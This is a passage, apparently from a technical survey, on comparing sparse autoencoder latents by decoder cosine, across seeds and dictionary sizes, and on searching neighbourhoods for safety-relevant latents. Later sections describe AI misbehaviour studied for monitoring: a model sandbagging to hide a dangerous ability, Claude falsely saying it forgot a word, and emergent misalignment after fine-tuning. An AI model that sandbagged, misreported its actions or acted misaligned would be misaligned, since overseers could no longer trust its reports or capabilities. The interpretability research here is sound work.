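Latents for Monday and Tuesday may fire together less often than chance would predict, as in the last row, because a token is rarely about both days. Rare latents can't have a strongly negative correlation, since both are inactive nearly all the time. The coupling detects this pattern easily, and Bhalla and colleagues treat strong couplings of either sign as evidence that latents belong to one family.

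They argue that decoder cosine fails because family membership depends on which latents fire together, not on where their decoder vectors point. The geometry of a circle gives this some support. If latents for the seven days of the week were spaced evenly around a circle centred on the origin, each would have a cosine of 0.62 with the days next to it, −0.22 with those two days away and −0.90 with those three days away. The average cosine between different days would be −0.17.

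Team Steer, however, found a weekday cluster in GPT-2 Small from decoder directions alone. The two results are compatible if the GPT-2 latents also share a large "day of the week" component, which would raise the cosines between them. The test by Bhalla and colleagues is also small, with nine latents and nine pairs within families, and they present the result as a picture without scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they pick latents one at a time, each for explaining what the earlier ones left unexplained, which favours latents with different directions. If they chose the top three in each family this way, the low cosines within families are partly a result of the selection.

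The Ising method also recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when run on a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with none chosen in advance. It found a group about measurement error in scientific texts that the researchers hadn't known about. They still call grouping latents after training a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the couplings.

### Similar effects on the output

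Steering by the same amount along two identical decoder directions has the same effect. When the directions are only close, the similarity of their effects depends on how later layers respond to the difference between them.

Near a given activation, the later layers act approximately like a matrix $J$ (no relation to the Ising couplings), which turns a small push $\mathbf{u}$ into an output change $J\mathbf{u}$. Stretching or shrinking some directions more than others changes the angles between pushes. Take two latents with directions proportional to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their cosine is 0.98. Suppose the later layers multiply the first coordinate by $t$ and leave the second alone. The output changes are then proportional to $(t, 0.1)$ and $(t, -0.1)$, with cosine

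$$\frac{t^2 - 0.01}{t^2 + 0.01}$$

| $t$ | Cosine of the output changes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.60 |
| 0 | −1 |

In the last row, the later layers do not respond to anything the two latents have in common, so near-identical directions have opposite effects. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves this extreme case. Conversely, if the later layers respond only to the sum of two coordinates, pushes along the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect.

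The paper measures similarity of effect by removing each latent's contribution on ordinary text and comparing the changes in output. If $J$ is the same for every input, this similarity equals $\rho_{jk}$ times the cosine of $J\mathbf{u}_j$ and $J\mathbf{u}_k$. The two latents for "the" therefore score 0, because removing them never affects the same token, even though steering with either has the same effect. Whether two latents have similar effects can thus depend on whether the test removes them on ordinary text or steers with them.

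The informal experiment on opposites included a small steering test in which the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B "How are you?" 20 times under each setting, and GPT-4o judged how the replies differed from unsteered ones. Adding the sad latent's direction made 8 of the 20 replies sadder, but subtracting the happy latent's direction made only 2 sadder. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but like the cosines, it suggests that sadness isn't simply the reverse of happiness in this dictionary.

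A latent in one layer can also affect latents in the next. Each transformer layer adds to a running total that it passes to the next layer, so researchers can compare decoder directions from adjacent layers, and some use high cosines to trace a concept through the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tests how many causal links this would find in the small model Pythia-160M. The study used three dictionaries, trained on the running total after layer 7, what layer 8's feed-forward block adds, and the running total after layer 8. Over 20 million tokens, it collected 262,735 triples in which a latent from the first dictionary and one from the second together predict a latent from the third, the target.

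They then removed the second latent's contribution on tokens where it and the first were both active, and measured the change in the target. In 38,125 triples, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of these triples, the first and second latents both had cosines below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

High cosine was still good evidence of a strong effect. Of the 3,211 triples in which the feed-forward latent had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target, 70% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. But these triples accounted for only 6% of the strong effects. Some of the other strong effects had a lower cosine because the target direction was a sum of several parts. A sum of $n$ equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each part, which is only 0.58 for three parts.

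The threshold for a strong effect may also be lenient. If Droste and colleagues computed the standard deviation over all tokens, a target that fires with strength 1 on one token in a thousand has a standard deviation of about 0.03, and a 6% drop in its firing would count as strong. The results were less pronounced in a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. There, 53.6% of the 12,139 strong effects had both cosines below 0.7.

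Decoder neighbourhoods may also help to predict how hard a latent is to steer. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied latents that fire more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each one, they looked for the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 such prompts by ten percentage points. They measured crowding as neighbour density, the average cosine between a latent and its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation means that crowded latents need a smaller push:

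| Model and layer | Latents in the dictionary | Latents that reached the threshold | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | About 16,000 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | About 65,000 | 89 | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | About 16,000 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | About 16,000 | 54 | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | About 16,000 | 73 | −0.55 |
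| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | About 16,000 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | About 131,000 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | About 131,000 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | About 33,000 | 98 | About 0 |

The correlations support a rough ranking at best. A regression on the crowding measures explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient itself. In Qwen3 8B, the correlation changed sign, to 0.28, when Khan and colleagues included the latents that never reached the threshold. All the experiments concern refusal, and the keyword test for it detected only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

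Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along a crowded latent also pushes along its neighbours, which add to the effect. But adding a vector to the activation has the same effect whatever other latents the dictionary contains, so the neighbours can't be the cause. Crowding more likely indicates that a latent points into a region of activation space that the model uses for refusal. Their follow-up on Gemma 2 9B fits this. The neighbours of easily steered latents had an average cosine of 0.129 with a refusal direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard ones. Khan and colleagues computed that direction by averaging the selected latents' directions. A useful control would check whether crowding still predicts anything once a latent's own cosine with the refusal direction is known.

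### Reading two points on a map

If two latents are neighbours on a map and also have a high cosine in the full space, their labels are more likely than average to be related, whether by a shared word, a shared subject or a similar level of abstraction. Steering along one also moves the activation along the other, and at a cosine very close to 1 the effects should usually match. However, the two may not fire on the same text. One may be a general latent and the other a specific one that fires in its place, or they may be two versions of one concept that divide the inputs between them. Running both on a sample of text would tell these cases apart.

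Distance between two latents on the map supports far fewer conclusions than closeness does, even when the cosine confirms that they are far apart. Adding equal amounts of their decoder directions changes the activation in different ways, but later layers can turn those changes into the same output. The latents may also fire together constantly, as the separate animal and dog latents do, or belong to one family, such as days on opposite sides of a circle. A claim that two latents are unrelated therefore needs evidence from their activations and from interventions, while the map can at least provide initial evidence that two latents are related.

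## How neighbourhoods change from one dictionary to another

Two latents can be close neighbours in one dictionary and have unrelated counterparts, or none, in another dictionary for the same layer. Differences in dictionary size, random seed, sparsity or training data can each cause this, and many comparisons change several of them at once.

### Latents for first letters

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that many groups of similar latents exist because the dictionary is too small or too sparse. In the earlier animal example, the combined dog and cat latents were similar because both included the animal direction. Peng and colleagues predict that a dictionary with enough latents, and enough of them active at once, will learn animal, dog and cat as separate directions, and the group of similar latents will disappear.

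They tested this on gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a whole text into one vector of 3,072 numbers. They trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and embedded 200,000 common English words one at a time. In each dictionary they looked for the latent that best detected words starting with "a", and for the best latent for each of 22 two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap". They chose the latents on half of the words and scored them on the other half. Two of the 23 beginnings shared a latent, which left 22 latents, or 231 pairs.

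The median cosine between these pairs was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The cosine between random directions in 3,072 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.018, so the median fell from eight standard deviations above chance to less than half of one.

The smaller dictionaries suggest that the similarity came from a shared "a" component. Peng and colleagues expressed the "ab" latent of a dictionary with 2,048 latents as a combination of directions from the largest dictionary, which gave 0.85 of "ab" plus 0.36 of "a". The "ap" latent contained 0.34 of "a". These shared parts alone would give the two latents a cosine of about 0.12. The best latent for "a" in the 2,048-latent dictionary fired on only 24% of "ab" words, compared with 95% in the largest dictionary.

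However, size may not be the main cause. The dictionary with 32,768 latents allowed 64 active latents per text, while the 131,072-latent dictionary allowed 128. The larger dictionary also trained for twice as long, with four times the weight on a loss term that revives dead latents. Peng and colleagues found that the latent for "a" got worse and then better as dictionaries grew, but this pattern disappeared when every dictionary allowed 128 active latents. They conclude that too few active latents may be the main reason for splitting. They also trained a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 128 active, but their comparison of cosines doesn't include it. The median cosine of its first-letter latents would help separate the effect of size from that of the number of active latents.

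The result means that a family of latents clustered in one dictionary can be scattered in a larger one, even if the larger one still has a latent for every member. It is also evidence against the expectation that larger dictionaries always have more clusters. Peng and colleagues suspect that the San Francisco latents near the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet are close together because Anthropic's sparsity penalty was also too strong. They haven't tested this, and a model that embeds whole texts may behave differently from a chat model's middle layer.

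### Matching latents one to one

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 12 in another. To compare dictionaries, researchers usually pair up their latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i} \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_i$ and $\mathbf{u}'_j$ are decoder directions from the two dictionaries. Take two invented dictionaries of three latents each, with these cosines:

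| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| P2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| P3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

P1 and P2 are both closest to Q1. Pairing P1 with Q1 leaves P2 with a poor partner, and the total is at most 1.40. Pairing P1 with Q2, P2 with Q1 and P3 with Q3 gives 1.95.

The algorithm finds this pairing by converting each cosine to a distance, $1 - \cos$, and subtracting the smallest distance in each row from that row. It then subtracts the smallest remaining entry in each column from that column. These subtractions lower the total for every complete pairing by the same amount, here 1.05, so they don't change which pairing is best. They leave zeros at P1–Q1, P1–Q2, P2–Q1 and P3–Q3. The pairing P1–Q2, P2–Q1, P3–Q3 uses only zeros, and since no entry is negative, it must be optimal. Larger tables usually need further adjustments before such a pairing appears.

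P3 gets a partner even though nothing resembles it. A pairing therefore needs a cut-off, and most studies use a cosine of 0.7.

### What a new random seed changes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. The two Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other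 eight.

Many latents without a counterpart in the other dictionary still have a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing well. Its assigned partner, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, fired on characters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activity, as Anthropic's were, had more latents in common than TopK dictionaries. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's maps, but overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's are far larger than any that Paulo and Belrose tested. They also learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which may partly explain why Team Steer saw similar maps for neighbouring Gemma layers.

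In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Around half of the latents had a match in at least 95% of them, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's result comes from the looser test, which ignores the encoder.

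The latents that rarely reappeared fired less often, and their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable latents. Their directions lay mostly in a smaller subspace, which was nearly the same from seed to seed. Different seeds seem to divide the same part of activation space in different ways, so a map may reliably show which region is occupied but not the individual points in it.

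Sparsity also affected these results. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, the share of latents that rarely reappeared grew from 5% to 12%. So raising this number, which may separate the first-letter latents, could also make individual latents less repeatable.

### Size and sparsity compared with a new seed

A new seed alone changes a dictionary so much that it is the natural baseline for judging any other difference between dictionaries. The table makes this comparison with Peng and colleagues' figures for gemini-embedding-2, showing the share of latents with a match at a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more.

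| Latents in the dictionary | Same size and sparsity, new seed | Same size, 128 active latents | Every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (32 active) | 92% | 76% | 59% |
| 4,096 (32 active) | 87% | 72% | 73% |
| 32,768 (64 active) | 54% | 50% | 48% |

In the two smaller dictionaries, changing the sparsity or the size removes many more matches than changing the seed does. At 32,768 latents, each of the three changes leaves about half of the latents matched. A researcher who compared that dictionary with a larger one, without also retraining it with a second seed, could easily attribute differences to size that a new seed would also have produced.

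Two dictionaries can have a high match rate but different neighbourhoods. In the animal example, the combined dog latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the separate dog latent, the cat latents match equally well, and the animal latents are identical. All three pairs pass the usual cut-off, so the match rate is 100%, yet dog and cat have a cosine of 0.5 in one dictionary and 0 in the other. A researcher could test neighbourhoods directly by taking each matched latent, finding the matches of its 15 nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, and counting how many are among the 15 nearest neighbours of the latent's own match.

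Latents with similar decoder directions may still have different effects on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs pass a test of output effects alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

### What the training data change

Dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them, even when the model stays the same. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. The low end is probably worse than changing only the seed would produce, since the seed comparisons found matches for 87% of latents in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54% in dictionaries of 32,768. Latents that fired often on both collections were the most likely to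 match.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and similar items. They compared these with Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same sizes. The medical dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance in activations, though this advantage would presumably shrink or reverse on general text.

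The listed latents from a medical dictionary include ones for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope list includes latents for medical imaging and blockages, but also for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and uses of "get". These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the medical latents has a counterpart in Gemma Scope. Matching latents by their decoder vectors would measure that share, but it would need a second medical dictionary, trained with a new seed, as a baseline. Without one, a low match rate could be due to the different seed as much as the different subject matter.

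### Putting two dictionaries on one map

Two dictionaries for the same layer can share a map, but if a training recipe rescales each activation dimension separately, the mapmaker has to convert the decoder vectors back before comparing directions. After the usual preparation, the mapmaker stacks the two decoder matrices, runs UMAP once on the combined set and colours each point by its dictionary. Adding the second dictionary to a finished map is risky, as Chari and Pachter's test with random points showed.

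Matched latents can distort the combined map. Suppose a latent has a near-copy in the other dictionary at a cosine distance of 0.02, while its closest relatives lie at distances of 0.70 to 0.82. With default settings, UMAP gives the copy the full weight of 1. The closest relative's weight drops from 1 to about 0.25, and the more distant relatives get almost as much. The map may show pairs of copies more clearly than families of related latents.

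One remedy is to merge near-copies into a single point before running UMAP, then colour each point by whether it comes from the first dictionary, the second or both. Gerasimov and colleagues merged latents from several seeds this way to build a new dictionary, with a cut-off of 0.7. A map needs a stricter cut-off, perhaps 0.9, because 0.7 would merge the combined and separate dog latents.

Unequal sizes also create regions that seem to belong to one dictionary. If 16,384 latents share a map with 65,536 and the two sets are thoroughly mixed, one point in five comes from the smaller dictionary. The chance that all 15 of a latent's neighbours come from the larger dictionary is $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%, so about 2,300 of the larger dictionary's latents would have neighbours only from their own dictionary by chance. The highest cosine between a latent and any latent in the other dictionary is a better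 measure, because it doesn't depend on the layout.

### Reading a region with only one colour

A region with points from only one dictionary may mark a concept that the other dictionary lacks. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding by Kissane and colleagues that dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text had no latents for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chats did. On a combined map of two such dictionaries for the same model, the refusal latents might form their own region. To check, a researcher can run the model on text that activates the region's latents and see whether the other dictionary's reconstruction error points along their decoder directions. If it does, the other dictionary fails to represent something the model computes.

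A region can stay similar, with nothing missing, when a dictionary splits it more finely. If one dictionary has eight latents where the other has one, a one-to-one matching pairs at most one of the eight with it and leaves the rest with poor partners. *Optimal transport* avoids this by allowing partial matches. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* gives each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation. It then distributes one dictionary's weights over the other's latents so as to minimise a total penalty, which is small for links between latents that fire together. In the paper's model of a clean split, each specific latent receives exactly its share of the broad latent's weight.

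Such a match can be lopsided. In a real pair from two seeds, both latents fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". The first sent 99% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so the second also covered something else.

The region may also be an artefact of one training run. Rare latents are the most likely to be artefacts, since Gerasimov and colleagues and Peng and colleagues found that they are the least likely to recur. In that case the other dictionary may cover the same subspace with different directions. A researcher can measure how much of a latent's squared length lies in the span of its 50 nearest latents from the other dictionary. This fraction needs a baseline, because it would be about 17% even for 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

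The most direct check is to train another dictionary with a new seed. If the region appears again, it probably reflects the training data or settings rather than the dictionary's starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents recurred from seed to seed, but many still received labels that predicted their firing well, so a convincing label on a region does not replace the second run.

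## Searching neighbourhoods for safety-relevant latents

To study or monitor a latent tied to deception or unsafe code, researchers must first find it among thousands or millions of others. One way is to start from a latent they already know and examine its neighbours. Published studies have mostly used the steps of this search separately, so an invented example is the easiest way to see how they fit together.

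### An invented search for deception

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a model with 2,304-dimensional activation vectors, and wants to find latents tied to deception. They can find a starting latent by writing several pairs of contrasting texts. In one text, a boy who broke a vase tells his mother that the cat did it, and in the other he tells her that he broke it himself. The researcher keeps the latents that fire on every text with a lie and on none of the honest ones.

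A few pairs are not enough when a researcher is testing thousands of latents. A latent that fires on a random half of all texts has a 1 in 64 chance of passing three pairs by luck, so about one or two in a hundred such latents would pass. With ten pairs, the chance falls to about one in a million.

Suppose one latent passes, and its strongest examples are scenes in which a character lies. The researcher computes the cosine between its decoder direction and that of every other live latent, in the full space, then sorts the results and reads the labels and examples from the top. The table also includes a latent much further down the sorted list. The two count columns give the number of new texts on which each latent fires.

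| Rank | Cosine | Label | New texts with a lie (of 50) | New honest texts (of 50) | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | Cover stories and alibis | 38 | 2 | Invents excuses |
| 2 | 0.41 | Lying | 14 | 13 | Uses the word "lying" more often |
| 3 | 0.35 | Fraud and scams | 21 | 1 | Writes misleading adverts |
| 4 | 0.31 | Keeping secrets | 17 | 3 | Withholds facts |
| 1,100 | 0.06 | Failing a test on purpose | 9 | 0 | Gives wrong answers to easy questions |

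The counts show that the latent at rank 2 is a false lead, although all four labels near the top look right. It fires about equally often on both kinds of text because it responds to the word "lying", including in sentences about people lying in bed. The researcher could discover this only by testing on texts that were not used to choose the starting latent.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* ranks checks of this kind by how much causal evidence they give. A high cosine similarity is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. Running one batch of text through the encoder takes almost no work and shows whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Removing the latent's contribution takes more work and shows whether a monitor built on the latent would detect the concept. According to the paper, even this does not show what happens when someone steers the model along the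 decoder direction, or whether the result holds on unfamiliar text.

Steering tests the effect of a push, but the test needs a control because neighbours share part of their direction. A push of length 1 along the cover-story latent also moves the activation by 0.46 along the starting latent's direction, which might be enough to make the model lie. The researcher can remove the shared part and steer with what remains. If $\mathbf{u}_s$ is the starting latent's direction, $\mathbf{u}_j$ the neighbour's and $c$ their cosine, the remaining direction, scaled to length 1, is

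$$\frac{\mathbf{u}_j - c\,\mathbf{u}_s}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

If this push still makes the model invent excuses, the neighbour has an effect of its own.

The researcher can then repeat the search from each confirmed latent, but the link to deception weakens quickly. Suppose a new latent has a cosine of 0.4 with the cover-story latent and is otherwise unrelated to the starting latent. Its cosine with the starting latent is about 0.4 × 0.46, or 0.18. After another step at 0.4, the cosine is about 0.07, which is no higher than that of the nearest of 16,384 random directions. Every new candidate therefore needs the same tests as the first ones. The researcher can reasonably stop when a round adds no latent that passes.

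The list misses the latent for failing a test on purpose, which matters for safety because a model could do this to hide a dangerous ability. The latent ranks 1,100th, so nobody would read its label. The researcher would find it by listing every latent that fires on the new texts with lies but not on the honest ones. Most of the documented searches compare activations in this way.

### Anthropic's four search methods

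Templeton and colleagues describe four ways to search their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries:

| Method | What the researcher needs | How it picks latents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | A sentence about the concept | Strongest activation on a chosen token | Often finds latents for wording or punctuation |
| Prompt combinations | Texts with and without the concept | Active on the first set and silent on the second | Covers only situations in the prompts |
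| Nearest neighbours | A known latent | Cosine between decoder directions | Ignores when latents fire |
| Attribution | A prompt and two possible next tokens | Estimated effect on the model's choice between them | Depends on the prompt and the pair of tokens |

They call targeted prompts their primary strategy. For some searches they asked Claude to write a variety of prompts on a topic, such as AIs pretending to be good. To find a latent for unsafe code, they trained a linear classifier on the latents' activations to distinguish secure programs from vulnerable ones in a small set. When they clamped the latent they found to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program that copied text into a block of memory one byte too small for it.

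Attribution looks for latents that affect the model's output, which may not be the most active ones. Write $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ for the scores that the model gives to two possible next tokens. The attribution of latent $i$ is

$$a_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the direction in activation space that most increases the score difference, so the product estimates how much the latent contributes to choosing token A. A researcher can compute this estimate for every active latent at once, whereas removing latents individually takes a separate run for each.

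In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five that mattered most for the answer, Sacramento, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest effect when removed, compared with three of the ten most active latents. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows why a search based only on strong activations could miss important latents.

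They also used attribution to study refusals. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" was a general harm latent that responded to text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

The paper covers neighbour search much more briefly. It reports that the method uncovered some interesting latents, and gives the neighbourhoods around the Golden Gate Bridge, immunology and inner conflict as examples. Its list of contributions credits Adam Pearce and Hoagy Cunningham with developing the method, and eight other researchers with finding the safety-relevant latents. Those eight may well have looked at neighbours too, but the paper does not indicate that neighbours led them to any particular safety-relevant latent.

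The methods suit different stages of a search. Prompts are the obvious way to find a starting latent, and neighbours can then suggest related latents that the prompts did not activate. Attribution works best when the researcher already has a behaviour to explain. Neighbour search is the only one of the four that needs no further runs of the model, so it adds little compute, but it does not show when a latent fires.

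### The forgotten word

Templeton and colleagues used the inner-conflict latent in a case study of deception, but they did not find it with a neighbourhood map. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a word and then asked it to forget the word. A transformer can't erase text that is still in its context, but the model reliably replied that it had.

They looked at which latents were active just before the model's final response and found one for inner conflicts and dilemmas. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

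A neighbour search from a deception latent might not have reached the inner-conflict latent, because inner conflict isn't a kind of deception. Templeton and colleagues cite the case as an advantage of dictionaries, since they might not have thought to test for inner conflict in advance.

The evidence comes from only one prompt. Two quite different latents corrected the answer, so it is unclear whether inner conflict plays a special part in the false reply. Steering with a dozen unrelated latents at similar strengths would show how easily any steering changes this answer. To use the inner-conflict latent as a warning sign, researchers would also need to know how often it fires when the model is honest about a hard choice.

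### Maps of latents for suicide risk

*Beyond Accuracy* used UMAP on latents directly relevant to safety. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of ALBERT, a small language model, to detect suicidal thoughts in Reddit posts. They fine-tuned one on real posts and the other on a mixture of real posts and ChatGPT-written posts about topics that were rare in the original data. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the final layer of each copy.

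The researchers assigned each latent to the topic whose posts activated it most strongly on average. They projected each dictionary's decoder directions with UMAP and coloured the latents for one topic at a time. Immigration, perfectionism and family issues had more latents, often in compact groups, on the map for the model trained on the mixture, while their latents on the other map were few and scattered.

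This describes latents that already have a topic, so it doesn't test whether a neighbourhood can lead to new latents. *Beyond Accuracy* calls its use of UMAP exploratory and warns that the clusters may depend on the settings. The method also assigns every latent a topic, even one that fires almost equally on all topics. The two maps come from separately trained dictionaries, and retraining with a new seed alone can change many of the latents. A simple test in the full decoder space would compare the average cosine similarity among latents with the same topic to the average after shuffling the topic labels.

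The study's numerical measure uses activations instead of decoder directions. It is the distance between average latent activations on posts about each topic and those on unrelated Reddit posts. This distance was larger in the model trained on the mixture for 11 of 13 topics, and for immigration it rose from 0.015 to 0.199. But the posts about the topics were synthetic and the unrelated posts were real, so the model trained partly on synthetic posts may have separated machine-written text from ordinary Reddit text, as well as one subject from another. The researchers left steering with latents to future work, so we don't know whether the coloured latents affect the model's decisions.

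### Searches that compare activations

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is the most detailed recent search by a developer. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers looked for the latents that change when this happens to GPT-4o.

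They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and ran the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these latents, adjusting the strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction along these ten latents made the models behave better.

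The strongest of the ten latents responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. A researcher who started from a latent for insecure code would probably not have looked for sarcasm among its neighbours.

Each latent's number in the study is its rank by activation increase. The ten are numbers 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so none of the nine latents with the largest increases is among them. A researcher who examined only the top 500 would have missed number 573. The steering test was essential, and it was feasible only because the ranking had reduced 2.1 million latents to 1,000.

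OpenAI found its ten latents without using decoder neighbours, and compared their decoder directions only afterwards, to check whether they all represented the same concept. The directions were significantly more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not equivalent. A neighbour search from the strongest latent might therefore have found some of the other nine, but that depends on how the nine rank among all 2.1 million latents by similarity to the strongest one, which the cosines between the ten don't show.

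*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used a similar approach on several models, with fine-tuning on both good and bad answers. Between 7% and 27% of latents changed their activation, and a small fraction of these accounted for most of the change. Latents for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active. Latents for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers selected about 30 candidates per model for steering. Ranking latents only by increases, as OpenAI did, would leave out latents such as those for refusal.

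Researchers can also find latents by comparing two sets of responses instead of two models. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, ranked latents by the difference between their average activations on safe and unsafe responses. They used the decoder directions only after selecting the latents, to build a subspace from which to start safety training. The resulting version of Gemma 2 9B gave safe responses up to 99.6% of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. This shows that the starting subspace was useful, but not that each selected latent concerns safety, because training then adjusted the weights.

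They also give a theoretical reason for selecting several latents. Suppose safe and unsafe responses differ in $r$ separate concepts. The difference between the two groups' average activations is a single vector, so it can recover only one of the $r$ dimensions. The decoder directions of the latents that differ between the groups can recover all $r$, provided each concept has its own latent and unrelated latents show no difference. Real dictionaries meet neither condition exactly, but the argument explains why several neighbours or candidates can be more useful than a single "unsafe" direction.

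Comparing activations requires a model or a set of responses that shows the behaviour, and it can only find latents that change on the chosen prompts. Neighbour search has neither limitation, so it could be useful for a behaviour that nobody has yet elicited.

### Searches that use decoder directions

A neighbour search can also start from a direction that isn't in the dictionary. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. The method ranks latents by $|\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u}_i|$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's weight vector, then ablates (removes) latents to test their effects. The ranking itself needs no activations. The paper includes a side test on a deception probe. As the title suggests, a latent that helps a probe recognise a property need not drive the corresponding behaviour.

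Templeton and colleagues built probe directions for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find latents. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most strongly, and steering with them mostly failed, even where steering with the latent worked. With only a few examples, a latent may be a better starting point than a probe.

The most direct test of whether neighbours help select latents is in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026). The paper starts from four existing methods that score latents by how their activations differ between wanted and unwanted outputs, then steer with the $k$ highest-scoring latents. Liu and colleagues suspected that feature splitting gives some useful latents low scores while closely related latents score highly.

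Liu and colleagues' method first collects a pool of more than $k$ high-scoring latents. It then goes down the pool from the highest score, selecting each latent together with its nearest neighbours in the pool, until it has $k$ latents. It reduces the push for each neighbour in proportion to its highest cosine with a latent selected for its score. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B with three tasks: making the model's text less toxic, changing its sentiment, and changing which source the model relies on when two conflict.

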